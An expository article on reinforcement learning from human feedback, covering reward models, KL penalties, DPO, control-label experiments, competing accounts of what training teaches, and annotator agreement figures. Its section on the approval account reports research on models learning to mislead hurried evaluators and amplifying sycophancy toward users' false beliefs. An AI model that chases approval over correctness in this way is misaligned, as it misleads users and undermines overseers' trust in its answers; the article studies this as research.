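# What reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches language models: label reliability and the evidence from controlled experiments

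## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then to improve machine-written summaries. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to a wide range of instructions, and the release of ChatGPT late that year made it widely known. Annotators disagree about many of the pairs they see, so researchers dispute what a model trained this way has learned. It may have learned what people value, how to win their approval, or to favour surface features such as length, or it may have learned to do little that it couldn't do before.

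The process starts from a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. It has a great deal of knowledge but has not learned to answer questions. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated, dated web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

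### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard RLHF method and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of the RLHF Book's example prompts is "How can I improve my sleep quality?"

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the base model learns to imitate those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage. The resulting SFT model answers the sleep question instead of continuing it as if it were text from a web page.

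The SFT model is a probability distribution over answers, called a policy in reinforcement learning, so two answers sampled for the same prompt can differ. Suppose answer A is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. Answer B is a plan with headings, a numbered list for tonight, a second list of daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble lasts. An annotator reads both and picks B, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

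A label of this kind contains very little information. B is more thorough than A, but it is also longer, more heavily formatted and more cautious about medical matters, and the label does not record which of these led the annotator to choose it. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that common practice keeps only the winner for training. "Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The annotator usually did not write the prompt, either. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to infer what the user wanted, and described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to "human values" at large.

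### From labels to scores

A reward model turns these records into a numerical score for any answer. It usually begins as a copy of the SFT model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores translate into choices:

P(annotator prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice. A gap of 0.2 means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer 55% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to the sleep question would not change them. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

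Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores B one point above A, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose B and 1.31 when the annotator chose A. If 100 people label the sleep pair and 73 choose B, the total loss is lowest when B scores almost exactly 1 point above A. If only 55 choose B, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2 points.

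Disagreement among annotators makes the gaps smaller, but the fitting still works. The formula represents every cause of disagreement with the same single quantity, so a 55–45 split produces a gap of 0.2 whether the annotators found the answers nearly equal, held firm and opposite tastes, or clicked without reading.

Real datasets do not have 100 labels for each pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that statisticians developed the model for matching players in games, and that its suitability for scoring text remains unclear, especially since each answer is compared with so few others. A chess player's rating comes from many games, whereas answer B's score comes mostly from what it has in common with winning answers to other prompts, which might be sound advice or the numbered list. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness,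 honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the labelling interface among the things this single score compresses.

### From scores to a changed model

In the last stage, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is still the textbook choice. Their 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels, so the annotators influenced this stage only through the reward model.

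The training does not simply maximise the score. It maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the SFT model it started from. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets its price. If the policy comes to give some answer ten times as often as the SFT model did, that answer costs 2.3β points of reward. This KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

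*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the objective's exact solution: the best policy gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that the SFT model gives B 40% of the time, and that B scores 0.2 higher. With β at 1, B's share rises to 45%. With β at 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, it rises to 83%, so a preference barely better than a coin toss has made B the more likely answer. The size of a change in a model's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how strong or reliable the underlying preferences were. Because the formula multiplies by the starting probability, an answer that the SFT model would never give stays at zero however high its score.

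Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this solution. DPO drops the separate reward model and scores each answer in the Bradley–Terry formula as β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's. This turns training into an ordinary classification problem. Each label raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

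### Win rates and their judges

Researchers usually report the outcome as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size on 85% of prompts. The win rate fell to 71% when the researchers put a few worked examples before GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. A win rate depends on the model used for comparison, and here a better prompt narrowed the gap without any training.

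The result of a comparison also depends on the judge, which is now often another language model. Rafailov and colleagues had human raters compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model, and the raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same summaries with instructions to pick the one that better covered the important points, it preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time. That rose to 54% when the instructions also asked which summary was more concise, because GPT-4 with the plainer instructions tended to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

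### Human labels in late 2026

Models now do much of the labelling too. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert describes AI feedback as the default and estimates that a preference label costs one to ten dollars or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb, which is more folklore than measurement, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are more consistent but more biased.

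AI developers still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a somewhat older model, includes human-preference data in the post-training set. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat such data as a competitive advantage. The proportion of human to AI labels in their latest models is not public, so we can only infer how far the results of experiments on open datasets apply to those models.

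Three other sources of reward now work beside the human comparison:

- **Written principles.** In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two answers and some principles, and picks the answer that fits them better. The rest of the pipeline stays as it was.
- **Automatic checks.** In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that such a check still leaves open what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.
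- **Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A judge model assesses the answer on each criterion, and the results add up to a score.

Some rubric-based methods still depend on preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a pairwise preference label. The labels affect the policy only through these two models, so the question of what the labels teach applies first to the rubric writer and the judge.

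### What "learned from the labels" can mean

A statement such as "the model learned caution from its preference labels" can mean that the model's behaviour changed during training, that different labels would have produced different behaviour, or that the model acquired a standard it now applies to kinds of prompt that no annotator labelled.

Comparing a model before and after training readily shows whether its behaviour changed. Ouyang and colleagues made this comparison at several points. Labellers rated GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with worked examples higher, the SFT model higher again and the RLHF models highest. The difference between the SFT and RLHF models shows that the RLHF stage as a whole had an effect, but it does not isolate the effect of the annotators' choices. The stage also introduces other factors, including many more customer prompts, practice on the model's own answers, and a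 reward model that keeps the tendencies of the language model it was copied from. The comparison cannot separate these causes because all the RLHF models in it learned from real preference labels.

To test whether the result of training depends on the labels, researchers repeat the training with different labels, called control labels, and keep the prompts, answers and algorithm the same. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the difference.

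The simplest control replaces each human label with a coin toss. In the sleep example, the Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model gives A and B equal scores, and likewise for every other pair. Since no answer scores higher than another, the best policy under the KL penalty is the SFT model itself. In practice, the reward model will fit some of the noise in the labels and the policy will drift a little, but this drift should average out over repeated runs. If the answers still improve consistently across runs, the improvement comes from something other than the annotators' choices.

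If a model trained on human labels outperforms one trained on coin-toss labels, the human labels carry some information, but the comparison doesn't show what that information is. To find out, an experimenter needs control labels that follow a known, trivial rule, such as "the longer answer wins". If a model trained on the length rule does as well as one trained on human labels, the test has found no evidence that the human labels taught anything beyond length. This doesn't show that annotators cared only about length, because the judge scoring the models' answers may favor longer ones, as GPT-4 did with the summaries.

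The length rule never contradicts itself, so a reward model can fit it with wide gaps between scores, and at the same β the policy will move further from its starting point than it would with human labels. A fair comparison therefore holds the KL distance equal or reports results across a range of distances. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL when they compared algorithms on film reviews. A sentiment classifier both supplied the labels and served as the true standard (the gold reward model), so they could measure exactly how well the policy learned that standard. DPO earned high reward at a small KL distance, which is good evidence that preference training can teach a simple standard from consistent labels, though human labels are inconsistent and don't follow a simple standard.

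Another of their baselines, a model trained to imitate only the chosen summaries of Reddit posts, comes closer to an ablation of human labels. It did not improve significantly on the SFT model, while DPO, which trained on both the chosen and rejected summaries, reached a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries. The contrast between the summaries evidently mattered. But both models learned from the same annotators' choices, and choosing summaries by length would also have provided a contrast.

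The most ambitious of the three claims is that the model learns a standard that carries over to new kinds of prompt. If the annotator preferred B for its sound advice, and the model learned that preference, its answers about tax or a broken boiler should also improve. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was English. But they compared it with GPT-3, so the SFT demonstrations alone might have produced the difference. They also showed that reward models predict the choices of new labellers nearly as well as those of the labellers who supplied their training data, but this is transfer to new people rather than to new kinds of prompt.

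Rafailov and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained summarisers on news articles. The DPO model won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and the PPO model 26%, down from about 61% and 57% on Reddit. The drop is hard to interpret because the reference summaries changed along with the articles. More seriously, the news results include neither the SFT model nor a model trained on control labels, so there is no way to tell how much the preference labels contributed to the 36%.

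Testing whether a model has learned a general standard therefore takes the same control runs as testing for dependence on the labels. The model trained on human labels and the model trained on a length rule are then both tested on kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Transfer alone is not enough, because a trivial rule also transfers. For example, a model that has learned to write at length about sleep will also write at length about boilers. The evidence that human labels taught more than length is the margin by which the model trained on them outperforms the length-rule model on the new prompts.

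## Four accounts of what the training teaches

Researchers expect different results from such control runs because they disagree about what preference labels contain. On the preference account, RLHF teaches preferences that people largely share. On the surface-feature account, it mainly teaches length, format and tone. On the selection account, it picks among behaviours the model already had. On the approval account, it teaches models to win evaluators' approval, whether or not their answers are right. Few researchers hold only one of these views.

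### The preference account

Most RLHF theory treats a label as an imperfect measurement of something real. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) puts the same idea in Bayesian terms, with the reward function as a hypothesis, the labels as evidence, and training as a search for the most probable hypothesis. It contrasts this with SFT, in which the model copies good behaviour and the standard behind that behaviour stays implicit. If RLHF recovers the standard itself, the model can apply it where nobody has written an example.

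Noise need not prevent this. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) assumes that no annotator knows what the population prefers, but that each annotation is an unbiased random draw from that preference, which is why collecting more labels helps. Suppose that sound advice would win 60% of comparisons if annotators made no slips, and that slips reverse 30% of the labels at random. Sound advice then wins 54%, so its margin above 50% shrinks from ten points to four. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, it takes about six times as many labels to show the smaller margin as clearly. A theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also predicts that noisy labels follow the same scaling law as clean ones, but only at a larger number of comparisons.

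Annotators may also make most of their errors when two answers are close in quality, where errors do the least harm. Sun and colleagues make this assumption and show that a reward model that agrees with the noisy labels will, with high probability, also rank answers in their true order.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives the boldest version of the account, crediting RLHF with the "superior writing abilities" of language models. It argues that annotators differ in writing skill, so a model that imitates them also learns from their worst work and cannot write better than the best of them. Their comparisons vary less. People can also judge writing that they could not have produced, much as someone who can't paint may still judge paintings well.

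*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that how far annotators need to agree depends on what the developer wants from them. If they stand in for the system's designers, there is one intended answer and disagreement is noise. If they give evidence about a fact, Condorcet's argument for majority voting may apply. When each of 101 annotators is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they report a community's standards, the spread of opinion is part of what the developer wants to know, and a majority vote discards it. If they have the authority to settle the matter, like a small legislature, there may be no correct answer to measure their judgments against.

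Ouyang and colleagues hold a modest version of the preference account. They say that the instructions, the paid setting and the employer all influenced their labellers' preferences. For most comparisons, they collected a label from only one contractor, so errors could cancel out only across different prompts.

### The surface-feature account

Collecting more labels averages out only random errors. If hurried annotators favour longer answers, more labels will reinforce that bias, and under a weak KL penalty even a slight bias can change the policy a great deal. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the reward models of the time "only model shallow aspects of human preferences".

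The argument depends on how a reward model fits its labels. Liu and colleagues set out a simplified version in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and training is a logistic regression on the differences in those features between the two answers. If length and thoroughness usually go together, as they did in answer B to the sleep question, many weightings predict the labels about equally well. Length has advantages as a predictor because every answer has a length, and it is the same property in an answer about sleep as in one about tax, whereas sound advice looks different in each subject.

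Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026) defines as reliance on correlations that are predictive in training but misaligned with the intended task. Besides length, it lists formatting patterns, confidence markers and template-like phrases as likely shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several such features at once, each of which carries some information about quality. Penalizing length may therefore just shift the training pressure to another feature, most likely expressed confidence or agreement with the user.

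Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since longer answers can be more informative. They object that the reward model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping the reader. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) blames the models rather than the annotators, arguing that preference models can put superficial patterns ahead of the substantive qualities that people value.

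### The selection account

According to the best-known account, from Zhou and colleagues (2023), an RLHF model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with its users. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), who quote this account in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, find three kinds of argument for it: a few examples are enough to adapt a base model, training needs to change only a few of its parameters, and a well-designed prompt can sometimes replace training altogether. They also think that words like "knowledge" are too vague, and offer a measurable version of the hypothesis.

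*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea in terms of character. In this account, a base model has to learn to simulate many people, real and fictional, to predict text well, and later training elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. All three authors work at Anthropic. They do not claim the idea is original, and they credit earlier writers including Andreas and janus.

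In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Hypotheses that predict the Assistant's reply gain weight, and the others lose it. This could explain transfer without assuming that the language model infers a general standard from the labels. Rewarding careful advice about sleep favours careful characters, who would also give careful advice about boilers. The persona selection model still allows training to teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so later training has to teach it.

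The mathematics of the KL penalty supports the selection account only weakly. The best policy only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, but a language model gives almost any string of text some probability. With β at 0.1, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than its rival becomes equally likely if it scores 1.4 points higher. Selection on that scale would be hard to tell from learning. The selection account is therefore substantial only if the good answers were fairly common before RLHF, or easy to bring out with a prompt.

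### The approval account

Evaluators can endorse the wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an answer's correctness from the rating a person with limited time gives it, and both from the reward model's score. People in a hurry overlook subtle errors and approve answers for being assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model trained on their ratings has the same weaknesses. When errors are hard to spot, a more persuasive wrong answer can therefore earn as much reward as a right one. Wen and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which human approval becomes a less accurate measure once it is the target.

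*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems. It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if, among the answers the starting model would give, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that correct the user.

The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.2 points higher than corrections, the best policy with β at 0.1 agrees 76% of the time. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise that to about 7%. Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores may come to dominate the model's output although corrections score higher on average.

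Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the labels, since optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. If raters favour answers that affirm the user's views, the learned reward will score those answers higher.

### If there was no preference to learn

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise an objection that affects the whole debate. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If many labels arise this way, "the model learned human preferences" has no clear meaning, because there was no settled preference for those labels to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should ask whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them.

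They consider the usual assumptions reasonable when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and work with an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. They mainly doubt labels for open-ended or value-laden judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

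A defender of the preference account can reply that inconsistencies average out at scale, or that a richer statistical model with separate parameters for each annotator can capture them. This is partly right, since an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. But they point out that the usual models do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or from one whose choices depend on how the question is worded. In the last case, averaging may preserve the effect of the wording.

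The objection weakens the preference account most. Labels that don't reflect settled preferences can still favour long or agreeable answers, which is enough for the surface-feature and approval accounts to hold. The selection account is largely unaffected because it concerns where the model's abilities come from and doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

### Where the accounts part

For the same reason, the selection account is compatible with most of the others. Shapira and colleagues in effect combine it with the approval account: RLHF reweights the responses the starting model would give, and the raters' bias determines which ones become more likely. The selection account does conflict with the strong claim in *Llama 2* that RLHF is what made the models superior writers. That claim is wrong if base models could already write that well when suitably prompted.

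The surface-feature and approval accounts overlap because length and confidence are surface features that also win approval. They differ over whether the error comes from the reward model or the evaluators, and so over the remedy. If the reward model has extended a mild human preference for length too far, people will often dislike the answers it scores highest, and training pairs in which the shorter answer is better should help. If the evaluators are misled, they will like those answers. They would then need more time, more expertise or better tools, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

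The preference and approval accounts agree when evaluators can check an answer. When evaluators can't, the difference is partly one of terminology, since many people may sincerely prefer an answer that agrees with them. A model that flatters them has learned a preference they share, though not a preference for truth. The factual disagreement is about whether evaluators' mistakes are random or tend in the same direction.

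Four changes to the training would help distinguish the accounts if each resulting model were compared with one trained on ordinary human labels. Most of the predictions are inferred from the arguments for each account, because proponents have seldom stated them. Random labels are the least informative change, because they should eliminate the gain from RLHF under the preference, surface-feature and approval accounts alike.

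| Account | Labels are random | Only length is rewarded | SFT alone | Evaluators cannot verify answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The gain over SFT disappears | Answers grow longer, but careful judges clearly prefer the model trained on human labels | Falls short, especially on qualities that people can judge better than they can write | Labels become noisier, and more of them make up for it |
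| Surface-feature | The gain disappears, along with the growth in length and formatting | Comes close to the model trained on human labels | Comes close if the example answers are long and well formatted | The reward depends even more on length, format and tone |
| Selection | Abilities stay the same, and little is lost if SFT had already brought out the right behaviour | The model gives longer versions of answers it could already produce | Achieves most of the gain, perhaps with few examples | No prediction of its own: the labels decide which of the available answers win |
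| Approval | Approval stops rising, for right and wrong answers alike | Approval rises only as far as evaluators mistake length for quality | Less flattery and less persuasive error, unless the example answers contain them | Approval rises faster than correctness, which may stall or fall |

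## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

The preference account depends on annotators' mistakes cancelling out, so it matters how many they make. Because most preference datasets have no answer key, researchers measure consistency instead of counting mistakes directly. They show the same pair of answers to two annotators and check whether both prefer the same one (inter-annotator agreement), or show it to one annotator twice, some time apart, and check whether the choice stays the same (test–retest consistency). Published inter-annotator agreement ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect, depending on the task and on how many conflicting labels the researchers removed first. Test–retest figures for preference labels are rare.

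### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. It looks better than it is, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each annotator picks A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26.

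Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label, so kappa can be useless when nearly all items get the same label. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should act on a user's known preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, discusses how imbalance and missing labels affect reliability estimates, and recommends also reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement. Preference comparisons mostly avoid this imbalance if researchers shuffle the order of the answers, because A and B then win about equally often.

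For labels on a scale of strength, researchers usually report a quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. A disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" therefore counts far more than one between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better". If two annotators both prefer B, one slightly and one strongly, they lower the statistic at least as much as if one slightly preferred A and the other slightly preferred B. A weighted kappa therefore doesn't measure how often annotators picked the same winner. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works for any number of annotators, even when each has labelled only some of the items.

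### Figures from the main datasets

Researchers most often quote the agreement rate from InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, which supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the training labellers had passed a screening test, so screening did not produce higher agreement here. Ouyang and colleagues also cite an earlier summarization project in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which suggests that using crowd workers was not the main cause of disagreement.

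Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset dates from the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which it calls poor. This figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. Anthropic selected its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them on agreement. The figure comes from about 320 pairs, so its margin of error is roughly five points either way. The paper also says those pairs may have been a poor sample, because its preference model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

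*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual labels behind two open datasets for which only combined labels had been published. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, and the difference between two answers' scores served as the preference. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even though the paper left out cases in which everyone had only a slight preference or none.

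More recent figures also vary. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement on 300 prompts checked by people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who were asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time.

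| Dataset or study | Whose labels | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022, history) | Labellers who supplied the training data | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT (2022, history) | Separate, unscreened labellers | 77.3% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (2022, history) | Researchers against crowdworkers | About 63% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
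| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | Weighted κ 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair, all labels kept | Weighted κ 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
| TaP (2025) | Annotators choosing A, B or a tie | Nearly 80% | *TaP* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | The three most similar labels per pair | Weighted κ 0.890 | Wang and colleagues |
| Persuasive arguments (2026) | People who passed both attention checks | 56.0%, α 0.118 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |

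Part of the spread comes from differences between tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-annotation studies and found that human coders reached an average alpha of 0.61 on the seven more reliable tasks and 0.28 on the other seven. Experts can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (another statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes would be most serious. Because the psychiatrists rated single answers, these figures cannot be converted into a rate of agreement on pairs.

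### How filtering raises agreement

Much of the gap between 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from filtering. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores in their first collection. Kappa rose to 0.706 after they and their vendor clarified the guidelines, kept the three closest annotations out of up to five, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they dropped samples on which the remaining scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

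Clearer guidelines may have made people more consistent, but selecting labels for agreement raises kappa even if nobody's judgement improves. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between A and B. At least three must choose the same answer, so keeping the three labels that agree most produces perfect agreement even though the labels are random. The effect is smaller with a longer scale or fewer annotators, but selection still raises agreement.

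HelpSteer3-Preference used a similar filter. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. They attribute the high kappa to this filtering and to strict recruitment and quality control. Because the kappa describes only the labels that survived filtering, it does not predict how often a new annotator would agree with them.

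Filtered agreement is still relevant to a model trained on the filtered labels, because the reward model learns from the consensus, not the discarded votes. InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from single labels, so the unfiltered rate applies to it.

### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of the noise rate, the share of labels that point the wrong way. Assume that every pair has one right answer, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e². Hence

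agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies about 25%. The persuasion study's 56% agreement would imply that 33% are wrong.

Majority voting quickly reduces errors of this kind. If each annotator errs 16% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time. If each errs 25% of the time, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. Even so, with four annotators who each err 16% of the time, about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter.

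A reward model could predict more than 73% of labels even though labellers agree with each other only 73% of the time. By the same formula, a model that always chose the right answer would match 84% of labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of their training labellers' choices, which on these assumptions means they were right about 83% of the time, roughly as often as a single labeller.

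All of this assumes that every disagreement is an error. If one annotator likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones, both may have labelled correctly by their own standards, and the 16% reflects a difference in taste. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same agreement rate can arise without any errors, because two annotators who each have an 84% chance of preferring B will agree 73% of the time. An agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

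Even where a right answer exists, the estimate is probably too low. Annotators who share a bias toward long answers will make the same mistakes, which the formula counts as correct labels. Variation in difficulty between pairs also lowers the estimate. Suppose annotators are always right on half the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They agree 75% of the time, so the formula gives a noise rate of 15%, but the true rate is 25%.

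The HH-RLHF figure also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers err equally often. If the researchers were wrong on only 10% of pairs, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were wrong on about 34%. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, infers a noise rate of only 10–15% from the same 63%. Independent errors at that rate would produce agreement of about 75–82%, so Wu's estimate is too low under the assumptions used here.

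Two other findings show that noisy labels can contain a common signal. The largest preference model trained on HH-RLHF agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority verdict on 72.0% of argument pairs, while individual people matched one another on 56.0%. Both results would follow if some individual errors cancel when many labels are combined. They don't show whether the remaining signal is quality or a shared bias.

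### The same person, asked again

Comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs would show how much of their disagreement is stable. If independent mistakes caused all of it, people would agree with themselves no more often than with each other. If firm differences in taste caused it, they would repeat their own choices nearly every time and still disagree with other people. The most widely used datasets do not allow this comparison because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, their annotators rarely judge the same output twice.

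*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often people repeat their own choices. Participants chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs in which they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for pairs in which they had called it "slightly better".

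That is low for people judging answers to their own questions, who don't have to guess what the user wanted. But the margin of error for 75 comparisons is about 11 points either way, and it is wider here because only ten people made them. Participants could also answer "about the same", so in some of the mismatches they may have switched to a tie rather than reversed their preference. The difference between strong and slight preferences looks plausible, but chance could have produced it in a sample this small.

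Ghafouri and colleagues found more repeats by searching two existing datasets of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a model that represents sentences as vectors to find pairs of items that were close in meaning and rated by the same person. Pairs needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms (the maximum is 1). The researchers called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

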